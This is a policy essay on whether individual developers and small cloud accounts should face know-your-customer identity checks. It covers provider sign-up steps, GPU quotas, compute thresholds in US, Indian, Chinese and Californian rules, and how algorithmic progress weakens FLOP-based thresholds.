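# Should individual developers and small cloud accounts face identity checks?

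## What small cloud accounts are and what an identity check involves

Cloud computing is the rental of computers over the internet. A customer opens an account, picks a machine in a data centre, uses it for an hour or a year and pays for the time. The companies that rent out the machines are called compute providers. Some, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, offer many kinds of computing. Others, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, mainly rent out the specialised chips used to train and run AI models.

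A small cloud account belongs to an individual or a very small organisation and uses little computing power. It may be free, paid or funded by credits. Hobbyists, students and young firms hold most of these accounts. To open one, they usually give an email address, a phone number and a payment card. Few providers ask for a passport.

Banks work under stricter rules, known as know-your-customer (KYC), which require them to establish who a customer is before or while serving them. For several years, researchers and governments have discussed extending these rules to computing power. Egan and Heim (2023) pointed out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that US cloud companies had no obligation to verify customers before giving them access to advanced AI chips. In early 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring cloud companies to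 verify foreign customers. India already had a broader requirement. A government direction of April 2022 obliges cloud providers to keep validated names, addresses and contact details for their subscribers, according to E2E Networks' *International Customer Validation Process FAQs*.

### How a person rents computing power

In the standard AWS sign-up process, a new customer enters contact details and then a card number. AWS places a small hold on the card, and the billing address has to match the one the bank has on file. The customer then enters a numeric code sent by text message or voice call.

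AWS is releasing a shorter sign-up to a limited number of customers. It starts from an existing Google, GitHub, Apple or Amazon login, adds an emailed code and some contact details, and only "might request payment information". Ganglani (2026) reports in *Claude Code Creates AWS Accounts via MCP* that Claude Code, an AI coding agent from Anthropic, can now open an AWS account from start to finish.

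Once the account is open, the customer chooses a machine and starts it. AWS bills by the second, with a one-minute minimum and no commitment. The most common kind of AI chip is the GPU (graphics processing unit), and the usual unit for AI chips is the GPU-hour, the use of one chip for one hour.

A new cloud account may not come with access to AI chips. Providers set quotas that limit how much of a resource each account can use at once. AWS measures most quotas in virtual processors, or vCPUs, which are slices of a machine's ordinary processor. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* lists default quotas of five vCPUs for standard machines and zero for the P and G families, which have the GPUs. Those defaults are for AWS's separate European cloud, but a guide from TU Delft, a Dutch technical university, also shows a quota of zero for G machines on an ordinary AWS account.

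A newcomer who wants a GPU on AWS has to request a quota, which is measured in vCPUs. AWS re:Post, the company's help forum, gives the example of a g4dn.xlarge, one of the small GPU machines, which counts as four vCPUs. A quota of eight allows two of them, and a third requires a new request. A single P5.48xlarge, a much larger machine, counts as 192 vCPUs. Customers must apply separately for each region where they want to run machines.

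TU Delft tells its researchers that AWS usually handles a quota increase in less than a working day. According to a forum answer on AWS re:Post, which is not a published policy, AWS approves small requests automatically and reviews large ones. During a review, it may ask what the machines are for and refuse if the answer is unclear. AWS states that it also raises quotas automatically as an account's usage grows. The quota is therefore already a crude stepped check that becomes stricter as a customer asks for more, though it tests the customer's plans and track record rather than their identity.

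### From GPU-hours to FLOP

AI researchers measure the size of a training job in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, typically adding or multiplying two numbers, and a job's total is a rough guide to how capable the resulting model could be.

Suppose a modern AI chip performs a round 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so one GPU-hour at full speed comes to 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and if this one averages 40% of full speed, it performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour.

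A hobbyist who rented that chip for every weekend of a year would use about 2,500 GPU-hours, or 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take more than two thousand times as much computing, about seven million GPU-hours, which is ten thousand chips running for a month.

The conversion matters because providers can do it without looking at anybody's work. They bill by chip-hours, which, as Egan and Heim note, convert to total operations. If an account has rented only enough chip time for 10^21 FLOP, no single job in it can have used more than that, whatever the customer was running.

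### Four kinds of small account

A free tier is a limited service that a provider offers at no charge, often with no end date. Google Cloud's free tier has no end date, although the company can change the offer with 30 days' notice. It includes one very small virtual machine, some storage and monthly allowances of about twenty other products, but no GPUs or Google-designed AI chips (TPUs).

Trial credit is a one-off sum for new customers to spend within weeks or months. The amounts are modest, and the terms change often. At AWS the trial comes as a "free plan", and AWS's *Track your Free Tier usage for Amazon EC2* lists six small machine types that count as eligible, none of them from the GPU families. Microsoft's *Azure free account terms & conditions* combine a credit with a year of selected free services. These were the terms in August 2026:

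| Provider | Credit | Time limit | AI chips | Proof at sign-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS free plan | $100, plus up to $100 for completing set activities | Six months, or until the credit runs out | No GPU machine on the eligible list | Valid payment method |
| Google Cloud | $300 | 90 days | No GPUs on virtual machines and no quota increases | Card or other payment method; in some countries also a bank account |
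| Microsoft | $200 | 30 days | No quota increases | Phone number, non-prepaid card, and a Microsoft or GitHub account |

All three companies limit the offer to one per customer or to people who have never been customers. Such a limit only works if the provider can recognise linked accounts (those run by the same person or group), and the card is one of the few ways it can do so. AWS says it requires a card to verify identity and prevent abuse.

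Pay-as-you-go is the ordinary paid account. It has no end date, and customers pay for what they use. Google customers need a paid account to use GPUs, and Microsoft customers need one to request a higher quota. Neither company's terms mention further proof of identity when a customer moves to a paid account. AWS customers can choose the paid plan on the first day and still receive the trial credit.

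Startup credits are much larger sums of free service for young companies that apply to a provider's program, such as AWS Activate. Activate is closed to accounts opened by the new short route, according to AWS's *Compare sign-up options*, and accounts on the free plan cannot use other promotional credits. A founder therefore has to complete the fuller sign-up and accept billing before receiving the larger sums. *AWS launches Student Rewards for university students* (Salivio, 2026) describes credits, training and an exam voucher for people whom AWS has verified as enrolled at a university. This check establishes the student's status, which can matter more to the provider than the student's name.

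Someone on an AWS free plan or a Google trial cannot rent a GPU machine. Small accounts can first do so on pay-as-you-go. A document check at free sign-up would therefore catch nobody in the act of training a model on rented GPUs, so the case for such a check has to rest on other kinds of misuse, or on the fact that a free account is the first step towards a paid one. Free accounts can often call AI models that the provider runs, but that is a different service from renting the chips.

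### Three levels of check

The lightest check is the contact check, in which the provider sends a code to an email address or phone and the customer types it back. This shows that somebody currently controls that address or number. AWS says it uses the phone number to verify identity and confirm who owns the account. The number does help confirm ownership, but it reveals little about identity because it may not lead to a name.

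A payment check establishes that someone can pay. The weak form is a temporary hold on a card. In the stronger form, the bank asks for a one-time code or a fingerprint, and AWS notes that banks send such codes only to the card's registered owner. The provider then relies on the bank's own KYC, in which the bank checked an identity document, so it does not have to check one itself. Microsoft's refusal of prepaid cards is consistent with this, because a prepaid card may have no verified holder. Microsoft says its phone and card checks are meant to validate that account holders are "real people and not bots". If Ganglani is right about Claude Code, the checks may not achieve even this narrow aim, because an agent acting for a person who has a phone and a card may pass.

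The document check requires a government identity document, often with a selfie. Indian rules make it a condition of service. Under the procedure in AWS's *Manage accounts in India*, an individual submits a tax card, voter card or driving licence. AWS checks that the document number is valid and that the name on the account matches the name associated with the document. The customer cannot use any AWS service until they pass.

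That procedure ties a name to a document but, as AWS describes it, does not check that the document belongs to the person submitting it, so a copy of somebody else's voter card might get through. A selfie is meant to close this gap. E2E Networks, an Indian cloud company, asks international customers for a photo ID and a matching selfie, which the payments firm Stripe processes. Indian individuals can do the same with a voter card or licence, or can use Aadhaar, the national identity number, with a code sent to the phone linked to it.

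Nearly every cloud provider collects a customer's name at sign-up, but outside countries like India, often the only test of what the customer enters is whether the payment card works. A rule that providers must "know" their customers could therefore mean either keeping the details customers enter or verifying them, and the two differ greatly in cost.

An identity check also differs from a check on intent, since a customer with a genuine passport could have any purpose. AWS's Indian sign-up asks for the account's "primary purpose" on the page that begins the document check, but the check covers only the number and the name. Providers can learn about purpose in other ways. They may ask questions when a customer requests a large quota, and Microsoft has the right to ask free customers for documentation of how they use the service.

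### What providers already collect

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the records that providers keep. It draws on interviews with providers and on the privacy policies of AWS, Google, Microsoft and three companies that specialise in AI chips, CoreWeave, FluidStack and Lambda. It found that providers typically collect legal names, email addresses, phone numbers, card and bank details, tax identifiers and government-issued identity documents, as well as each customer's location, device, language and internet address. The paper does not claim that every provider collects all of these from every customer, and the sign-up pages above show that many do not ask for identity documents.

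Their assessment of which records a customer can falsify is more useful for this debate. Customers may be able to fake much of the personal information. Billing records, which cover the hardware a customer requested and the hours it ran, are "highly difficult or impossible" to alter. Technical measurements, such as power draw and traffic between machines, fall in between. A customer can disguise them by changing how a job runs, though this probably slows the job. Cloud services are normally designed so that the provider can't see a customer's code and data.

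A provider knows how much an account has used far better than it knows who is using it. If one person holds ten accounts, the provider has an accurate total for each, but to add them up it has to rely on names, cards and addresses, which are the easiest details to fake. Much of the disagreement over small accounts is about how serious that weakness is.

Heim and colleagues judge identity verification "likely feasible", but they have large customers in mind. A provider has few such customers, so it can investigate them as a bank would a risky client, and even commission an intelligence report on who really owns a company. No provider could do that for every student with a trial credit. For small accounts, the realistic choice is between the three levels of check, and opinions on that choice fall into four camps.

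Some people want every account, including free trials, tied to a verified person before it can run anything. Others, including Egan and Heim, would check only customers who rent enough computing power to train the most capable AI models. Opponents of identity checks for individuals don't want providers to demand documents from private individuals at any level of use. Still others would start with a working contact and a valid card, then make the checks stricter as use or signs of risk increase. This approach requires choosing a verification floor, the level below which a provider requires no document check.

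## The case for checking every account, including free trials

Supporters of universal checks argue that attackers rent servers through disposable accounts. An attacker uses one briefly and drops it once somebody notices, by which time the next is ready. This was the US Commerce Department's main argument when it proposed identity rules for cloud companies in January 2024. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the department blamed "temporary registration and ease of replacement" for making foreign attackers hard to track. It said these attackers had used American cloud services to steal data, spy and threaten critical infrastructure.

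When a provider closes an account, the person behind it can open another with a new email address and card number. If the provider has verified that person's identity, it has a better chance of recognising them next time. Identity checks would also help providers enforce the one-trial-per-customer limits that AWS, Google and Microsoft already set.

Many attackers want servers for something other than computing power, so even a small account is useful to them. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, described Chinese and Russian hackers who rent American servers to get a domestic internet address. Their traffic then looks local, and the National Security Agency is not allowed to monitor American networks. A very cheap machine can supply such an address as well as an expensive one, so exempting accounts below a threshold of GPU-hours or FLOP would miss this kind of abuse.

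Attackers can also exploit any exemption. They can use free trials if providers check only paid accounts, or open several accounts and spend $99 a month on each if checks begin at $100. American banks offer a precedent for checking everyone, since they have to identify the holder of an ordinary account however little money is in it.

Identity checks could also help police investigate attacks. Police can order a provider to hand over its records on a customer, but this achieves little if those records contain only a throwaway email address. Commerce argued that foreign resellers, which buy cloud services from American companies and sell them on, make this worse because they may not track identity at all. It added that attackers constantly switch servers, which makes it harder to identify and warn victims.

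Identity checks could make mass registration more expensive, even if some names are false and a determined attacker could still get one account. An attacker who needs fifty accounts would need fifty identities that pass, and an investigator can link accounts that share a payment card or an internet address.

### What the 2024 proposal covered

The proposal goes back to Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on January 19, 2021, the day before leaving office. The order gave Commerce 180 days to propose rules, according to the law firm Steptoe. Commerce asked for comments that September and published the proposal on January 29, 2024. By then President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, on AI, which added duties for large training runs and for foreign resellers.

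The proposal applied to "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose. The definition expressly included "complimentary or 'trial' offerings", so an AWS free plan or a Google trial would have counted. It also covered content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their visitors, and proxy services, which pass on a user's traffic, but not domain name registration. A free account used only to send questions to an AI model run by the provider probably falls outside the definition too, because the customer is not installing any software.

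American providers and resellers would have had to comply. Commerce estimated their number at 25 to 1,837, depending on how many telecoms resellers also sell cloud services. It left out the foreign subsidiaries of American companies.

Each provider would have written its own customer identification program, suited to its size and risks. Commerce set the minimum data as:

- name and address
- means and source of payment
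- email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses used to reach or manage the account

The proposal is inconsistent about whose data providers would have to collect. Its introduction says they would collect the minimum data from all prospective customers, including Americans. The text of the rule, which AGORA's database of AI laws reproduces as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), requires the itemised list only for potential foreign customers and foreign owners. From everyone else, providers would collect enough to decide whether the customer was a "US person". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, also read the list as applying to foreigners (CDT, 2024). On either reading, every new customer would have had to answer some questions.

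Individuals covered by the requirements would have had to give their full legal name, a home or business address, the places from which they would use the service, and payment details, which could be a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet. The provider would also have logged the date and time of each visit to the account. AWS's shorter sign-up, which may not ask for a card, would have been hard to reconcile with the payment requirement.

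### Verification, and the passport that nobody required

The proposal required providers to verify only foreign customers and did not require those customers to provide a passport, though people often describe it as a passport check for every cloud customer.

The standard for foreign customers was a "reasonable belief" that the provider knew who they were. A provider could meet this standard using documents, other methods or both, as long as it put its method in writing. Banks, for example, can check a customer's details against a credit agency's records or ask another bank. Commerce left out national identification numbers because it had concluded, after the first round of comments, that verifying them would be unduly burdensome and was unnecessary.

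Commerce also asked whether it should require specific methods, "such as email or payment verification", for all prospective customers. Many small accounts already go through these checks. An emailed code would hardly give a provider a reasonable belief about a person's identity. A card might, if the issuing bank had confirmed who held it, but the proposal didn't settle the point. The burden on a hobbyist abroad would therefore have depended heavily on the provider. One company might have accepted the bank's confirmation, while a more cautious one might have asked for a passport and a selfie.

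The rule generally required verification before the account opened. Each provider also needed a plan for customers it could not verify, stating when it would refuse an account, what a customer could do while checks continued, and when it would close an account or watch it more closely. It could, for instance, let customers start with restricted permissions. The provider also had to offer some form of redress to honest customers who failed the check or whose details a fraudster had used.

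Providers would have had to keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. They would have had to store a copy or description of any document they relied on, and let only staff who needed the records see them. Every year they would have had to certify their programs to Commerce and report how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer. Violations could have brought civil or criminal penalties. Providers with approved programs against abuse could have applied for an exemption.

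Suppose a student in Nairobi and a student in Ohio both want a free trial from an American provider. The student in Nairobi has to supply everything on the list and wait for the provider to verify it, while the student in Ohio only has to show that they are a US person, and the rest of the rule no longer applies. A Kenyan student living in Ohio would be treated the same as an American there, because the definition of a US person includes anyone located in the United States.

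The rule covered small accounts but left a large class of them unverified, so it fell short of the view that every account should be traceable to a verified person.

### Who wanted everyone verified

Commerce received 21 comments in 2021 and reported that commenters "generally supported" verifying all prospective customers. Many also wanted record-keeping across a broad range of services, and some opposed any exemptions. Others argued that attackers were skilled enough to avoid the checks, or asked to be allowed to match checks to risk. Most expected substantial costs.

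The proposal doesn't name the supporters, but it does report that many commenters wanted American police to regain access to data on who owns domain names, which European privacy law had made harder to get. RightsTech's *Rightsholders Want U.S. KYC Proposal to Include Domain Name Services* (2024) reports that prominent copyright owners wanted the identity rules to cover companies that register domain names, partly to fight piracy. Some of the same interests may well have commented in 2021, but we can't confirm that from the summary. The 21 comments were also voluntary, so they are weak evidence of opinion among cloud customers, who had little reason to follow a Commerce Department docket.

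Commerce received many more comments in the second round, with 522 submissions on the 2024 proposal, according to *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. Some warned that well-meaning AI developers would move to foreign providers to avoid the checks.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, gave more careful support. Its *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* recommended that Commerce proceed for now with customer identification alone. CSET thought the programs would help providers spot potentially malicious customers, but wanted Commerce to work with providers on checks that were effective without being costly. Its support was for this rule, which requires verification only of foreign customers, and does not extend to checking every American hobbyist.

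### Where the proposal stands in December 2026

The proposal appears to be dormant. It binds nobody, and there is no sign that Commerce has issued a final version.

The rule is based on two executive orders. President Trump revoked the 2023 AI order on January 20, 2025, but the 2021 order remains in effect. A presidential notice of March 24, 2026, in the Federal Register (2026), continued the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks and listed the 2021 order among the steps taken to address it. Commerce could therefore still finish the part of the rule that deals with customer identification.

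The 2023 order behind the part on AI training is no longer in force. That part would have made providers report foreign customers whose training runs could produce a large model useful for cyberattacks. The same order was the basis for making foreign resellers verify their own customers, which matters more for small accounts. Without that duty, an attacker refused by an American company could try a reseller abroad that asks fewer questions. The 2021 order mentions people who sublet cloud services, so Commerce might be able to restore some of the duty, but it would need a new legal argument.

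The Department of Commerce's published plans give little reason to expect a final rule soon. Its *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year lists three main actions for the bureau that wrote the proposal, and this rule is not one of them. The rule is also missing from *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a 2026 list of pending, completed and withdrawn rules from the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That list covers only rules affecting international trade, so the omission is weak evidence.

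The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, targets much larger customers. It restricts the supply of advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip power, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres have to investigate who owns and controls their customers, but the rule does not apply to a student on a free trial.

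### India and China

India and China have gone further than the American proposal, and their rules are in force.

On April 28, 2022, India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued directions to data centres, cloud companies, and providers of virtual private servers and virtual private network (VPN) services. These companies must record each customer's validated name, address and contact numbers, the IP addresses the customer uses, the dates and purpose of the service, and who owns the customer if it is a business. They must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves, compared with two years in the American proposal.

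The directions do not exempt small accounts, and they apply to Indians and foreigners alike. They do not specify how cloud companies should validate a name. AWS has settled on the document check described earlier, so anyone who wants a free account in India must provide a document before starting the trial. The law also obliges the provider to record the customer's purpose, which would explain why the AWS form asks about "primary purpose".

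The Indian case suggests what a flexible American standard might become. A rule that requires only "validated" details, or a "reasonable belief", lets the provider choose the method. A large provider with millions of customers may well choose to check documents, because a document is easier to show to a regulator than a judgement about somebody's bank card.

China's requirement comes from its Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017. Companies that connect users to the internet, register domain names or let people publish information must obtain their users' real identities and refuse service to anyone who does not provide them. Cloud companies apply this as real-name registration. On Alibaba Cloud, the country's largest provider, customers must complete it before buying a server in mainland China.

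An individual typically gives an identity card number and passes a face scan, or links an account with Alipay, a payment service that has already verified their name. The second route works like a strong payment check. Foreigners who want a mainland server must register too, usually with a passport. Anyone who hosts a public website on the server, even a hobby page, also has to file details of the site and its owner with the authorities.

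Both countries already had the systems needed for this. Most adults have a national identity number, and sellers of SIM cards have to identify buyers, so even a code sent to a phone can be traced to a name. In the United States, by contrast, people can buy a prepaid phone without showing any document. A universal rule there would require building much of this system from scratch or relying on the banks, and customers would notice the change more.

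India and China show that a large provider can verify every account, including free ones, and still do business, which counters the objection that universal checks are unworkable. This does not establish whether the checks reduce abuse.

### Finding the foreigners means questioning everyone

Critics of the American proposal object most strongly to its attempt to verify only foreigners, because a provider doesn't know who is foreign until it asks. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argued that the rule would therefore force providers to collect and keep data on transactions that involve only Americans, and that this exceeded the Commerce Department's powers (CCIA, 2024).

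The rule's wording supports much of the complaint. It required providers to use "reasonable due diligence" to establish the true identity of anybody who claimed to be a US person. This makes sense because a foreign attacker would claim to be American, and might even have an American internet address from renting a server in Virginia. If providers take customers at their word, they will identify only the honest foreigners, but testing the claim properly means verifying Americans as well.

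The Commerce Department asked commenters whether the data it proposed to collect would let providers tell foreign customers from others, and what more providers would need if it didn't. It also asked whether providers should have to delete data on accounts that turned out to be wholly American. Deletion would reduce the loss of privacy, but customers would still have to hand over the data first. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that shared the government's aim, warned in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that creating and sharing these records would put customers' privacy at risk.

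Supporters of universal checks can accept the critics' reasoning and conclude instead that providers should verify everybody, as India does. That rule would be more coherent, and foreign customers could no longer avoid checks by falsely claiming to be American. But the 2021 order covers only foreign persons and relies on emergency powers against threats from abroad. Verifying every American who uses a free trial would probably require a new law, which members of Congress would have to defend to the Americans it covered.

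## The case for checking only customers who rent large amounts of computing power

A narrower rule would exempt nearly all of those Americans. In 2023 Egan and Heim proposed that compute providers run full identity checks only on customers who rent enough computing power to train a model on the scale of the best ones then available. They suggested setting the initial threshold at the number of FLOP used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2.

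Egan and Heim worry mainly about future "frontier" models that might help non-experts design biological weapons or carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, rather than about stolen data and throwaway servers. Nobody can reliably predict when such abilities will appear, but more computing power typically makes a more capable model, so they focused on the customers using the most of it. Checking those customers would show a government who was building the next generation of models, possibly before the models were finished. It would also expose a gap in export controls, since a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could still rent one. Renting even has an advantage for the regulator, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas an exported chip can't be recalled.

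Checking only large customers would affect few people, and providers could do it using their billing records. Egan and Heim thought their threshold would capture only a handful of models in 2023. They cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, and a customer with that budget could afford the cost of an identity check. Banks, by contrast, check nearly everyone, and Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022.

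Egan and Heim considered monitoring the computing behind all AI models and rejected it. They argued that it would burden the industry and collect "too much information to be useful". An official who received a report on every student's image classifier would struggle to spot a project that mattered.

However, their recommendations include a tiered scheme, built on the 2021 executive order, in which every cloud customer would go through "light touch" KYC and only the largest would face a full investigation. They don't define the light version. A valid card and a working phone number might be enough, in which case little would change for most hobbyists.

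### How a customer reaches the threshold

Most customers large enough to matter would be obvious from the start. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips wired closely together, and these are scarce enough that customers have to ask for them in advance, usually through a sales team. The provider could complete its checks before signing the contract.

Other customers reach the threshold gradually. For them, Egan and Heim suggest that the provider keep a running total of chip-hours and set warnings, for example at 50% and 80% of the threshold. The provider would start the identity check before the customer reached the threshold, and would end their access if they reached it without completing the check.

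Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At the rate worked out earlier, 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour, that is about 14 million GPU-hours. The first warning would come at 7 million GPU-hours and the second at 11 million. The hobbyist who rents one chip every weekend uses 2,500 GPU-hours a year and would get the first warning after about 2,800 years.

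Egan and Heim expect few customers to use an amount of computing power close to the threshold. Most would use far less, and a small number would use far more. If this is right, the exact threshold hardly matters to individuals.

The running total counts all the computing a customer does, including failed experiments. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times as much computing as the final training run. A customer could therefore pass a threshold of 2 × 10^25 operations while developing a model whose final training run uses only a quarter to a half of that, which makes the scheme stricter than it looks. It also produces false alarms, because a company that runs a popular chatbot could pass the threshold without training anything. The way the chips are networked offers a clue about whether a customer is training a model or running one, but providers can't always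 tell.

For customers above the threshold, the provider would collect incorporation papers and lists of directors. It would also collect the dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers of key staff and of the people who ultimately own or control the company. It would check these details against official registries and ask in general terms what the computing was for. It would report to the government any customer who matched a "high-risk" profile, whose warning signs include an unexplained source of funds, a place on a sanctions list, and a request for far more computing than leading models use.

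Customers could try to stay below the threshold by splitting their work across accounts, and Egan and Heim propose that providers share information to catch those who do.

### California's clause for computing clusters

California came close to enacting a version of this idea. SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of large AI models, would have required anyone operating a "computing cluster" to check customers who used enough computing power to train a "covered model". The bill initially defined a covered model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It set a lower limit for models made by adapting an existing covered model.

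The operator would have had to establish the customer's identity and business purpose, and record their means of payment, email address and phone number. It would also have had to keep records of the IP addresses used, be able to shut the customer's work down promptly, and assess whether the customer meant to train a covered model. If the customer came back for another job of that size, the operator would have had to validate the information and repeat the assessment.

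The items resemble those in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, but almost nobody would have had to supply them. A cluster counted only if its machines could together perform at least 10^20 operations a second, which would take about 100,000 chips if each performed 10^15. A student renting one GPU inside such a cluster would not have triggered the duty, and many smaller providers would have had no duty.

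Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, the narrower law California passed a year later, applies the 10^26 threshold to developers but does not require cluster operators to check their customers.

### "Significant" computing power in the November 2026 rule

The federal government has since adopted its own size threshold for the narrower purpose of export control, in its interim final rule on remote access. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that American export controls did not cover providing computing power through the cloud.

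Under the new rule, anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that passes the "significant" threshold of 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP) for companies from Macau or the arms-embargoed countries. A company based elsewhere also counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those places. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that operate as one by sharing resources and balancing work among themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, saying they do not pose the same threat.

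A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H200 performs 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, according to Tom's Hardware. The threshold therefore equals about 758 H200s or 577 MI325Xs.

In practice, an individual could not reach the threshold. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, renting 758 chips would cost about $1.1 million a month. The rule is also written for companies with a headquarters, which a private person does not have. A one-person company in Shenzhen could qualify legally, but it would have to spend the same amount.

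A high threshold does not guarantee that providers will question only large customers. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as covering computing supplied to "companies" in the listed countries, and suggests that operators consider separating those customers from the rest, while Wiley Rein describes it as covering computing supplied to "an entity". If a data centre has to add up the computing it supplies to all its customers from those countries, a Chinese start-up renting eight chips would count towards the total, and the operator would need to know where even its small business customers were based. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027. Data centres that were already supplying this much computing to the listed companies have until mid-February to get a licence.

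The rule also doesn't account for how long a customer keeps the chips. It uses TPP, which measures how fast they can work, whereas Egan and Heim's scheme counts the total computing a customer has used. A company just under the limit, running its chips at 40% of full speed, could perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, nearly half of what Epoch AI estimates went into GPT-4.

Since January 2026, some licences to export AI chips to China have required the recipient to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, according to the Federal Register (2026).

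The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export-control law to remote access. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) described it or something similar as likely to advance. It was still not law on December 4, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) listed it among forthcoming legislation.

### What algorithmic progress does to a threshold

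All these thresholds use computing power as a stand-in for how dangerous a model might be, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. If the legal threshold were still 10^26 FLOP by then, a customer could train an equally capable model with less than 3% of the computing that triggers a check.

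The table continues the calculation, using the same GPU-hour as before and a price of $2.

| Years from now | FLOP for the same ability | GPU-hours | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 69 million | $139 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 12 million | $23 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.9 million | $3.9 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 320,000 | $640,000 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 54,000 | $107,000 |

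The later rows are less certain than the earlier ones. The sixfold rate is an estimate based on past progress, and progress could slow down or speed up. A company may also keep its best methods secret for a while. A small team would need data and skilled people and would go through many failed runs, and the table leaves out those costs. Still, a fixed threshold would not stay useful for long unless the rate were badly wrong.

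There is already evidence that 10^26 is too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of those models advanced the frontier, and a rule that covered only final training runs above 10^26 would have missed them. Egan and Heim's running total would catch more models, since development takes two to four times as much computing as the final run. A customer with a final run of 5 × 10^25 would probably exceed the threshold, but one with a run of 10^25 probably would not.

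Kaplan adds that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have typically been too high. A government that relied on outside estimates to base its threshold on the leading models of the day would tend to set it too high from the start, so it would need figures from the developers themselves.

With the same methods, more computing still generally makes a more capable model, and Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But the level of danger that corresponds to a particular number of FLOP changes over time.

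### Revising the number

Egan and Heim anticipated this problem. They wanted a "dynamic" threshold that government and industry would review regularly, and they named better algorithms as a reason to lower it. Similarly, under SB 1047, a state agency would have set the computing threshold from January 2027.

The government can revise the threshold, and its view of what counts as a lot of computing has already changed. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule treated exports of up to 26,900,000 TPP a year to one recipient (about 1,700 H200s) as a low amount that posed no significant security risk, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*. Less than two years later, the threshold for "significant" remote access is 12,000,000 TPP. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covered chips shipped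 to buyers outside the listed countries and the second covers computing rented to companies from those countries.

Slow rulemaking is a bigger problem. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and formally did so in November 2026. At sixfold a year, efficiency would have improved about fifteenfold in those eighteen months. A regulator that took that long to change a FLOP threshold would always be using an outdated one. A rule that lowered the threshold automatically each year would avoid the delay, but it would rely on a forecast that might be wrong.

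How far the threshold should fall depends on what the check is for. If a government wants to know who is building the most advanced models, the threshold can stay near the computing power those models require, far above what individuals use. If it wants to know who is building any model above a fixed level of danger, the threshold has to fall as methods improve. If it fell sixfold each year, a threshold of 10^26 would reach the weekend hobbyist's yearly use in just under six years, and providers would then be checking the people Egan and Heim wanted to leave alone.

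Egan and Heim argue that the threshold need not keep falling, and could rise again as society gets better at handling a given danger, for example through regulation. A model that could break into most computer systems in 2026 may be much less of a threat once everyone has patched the flaws it exploits. I don't expect defences against biological weapons to improve that quickly, so the same threshold may not suit both risks.

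### Dangerous work that needs few chips

Some dangerous work needs little computing power. Egan and Heim concede this, and cite an experiment with a drug-discovery model. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes changing the model to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours on the company's own server, it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. Nobody made the molecules, and making them would have been much harder than listing them. But the job used far less computing power than any threshold based on frontier training.

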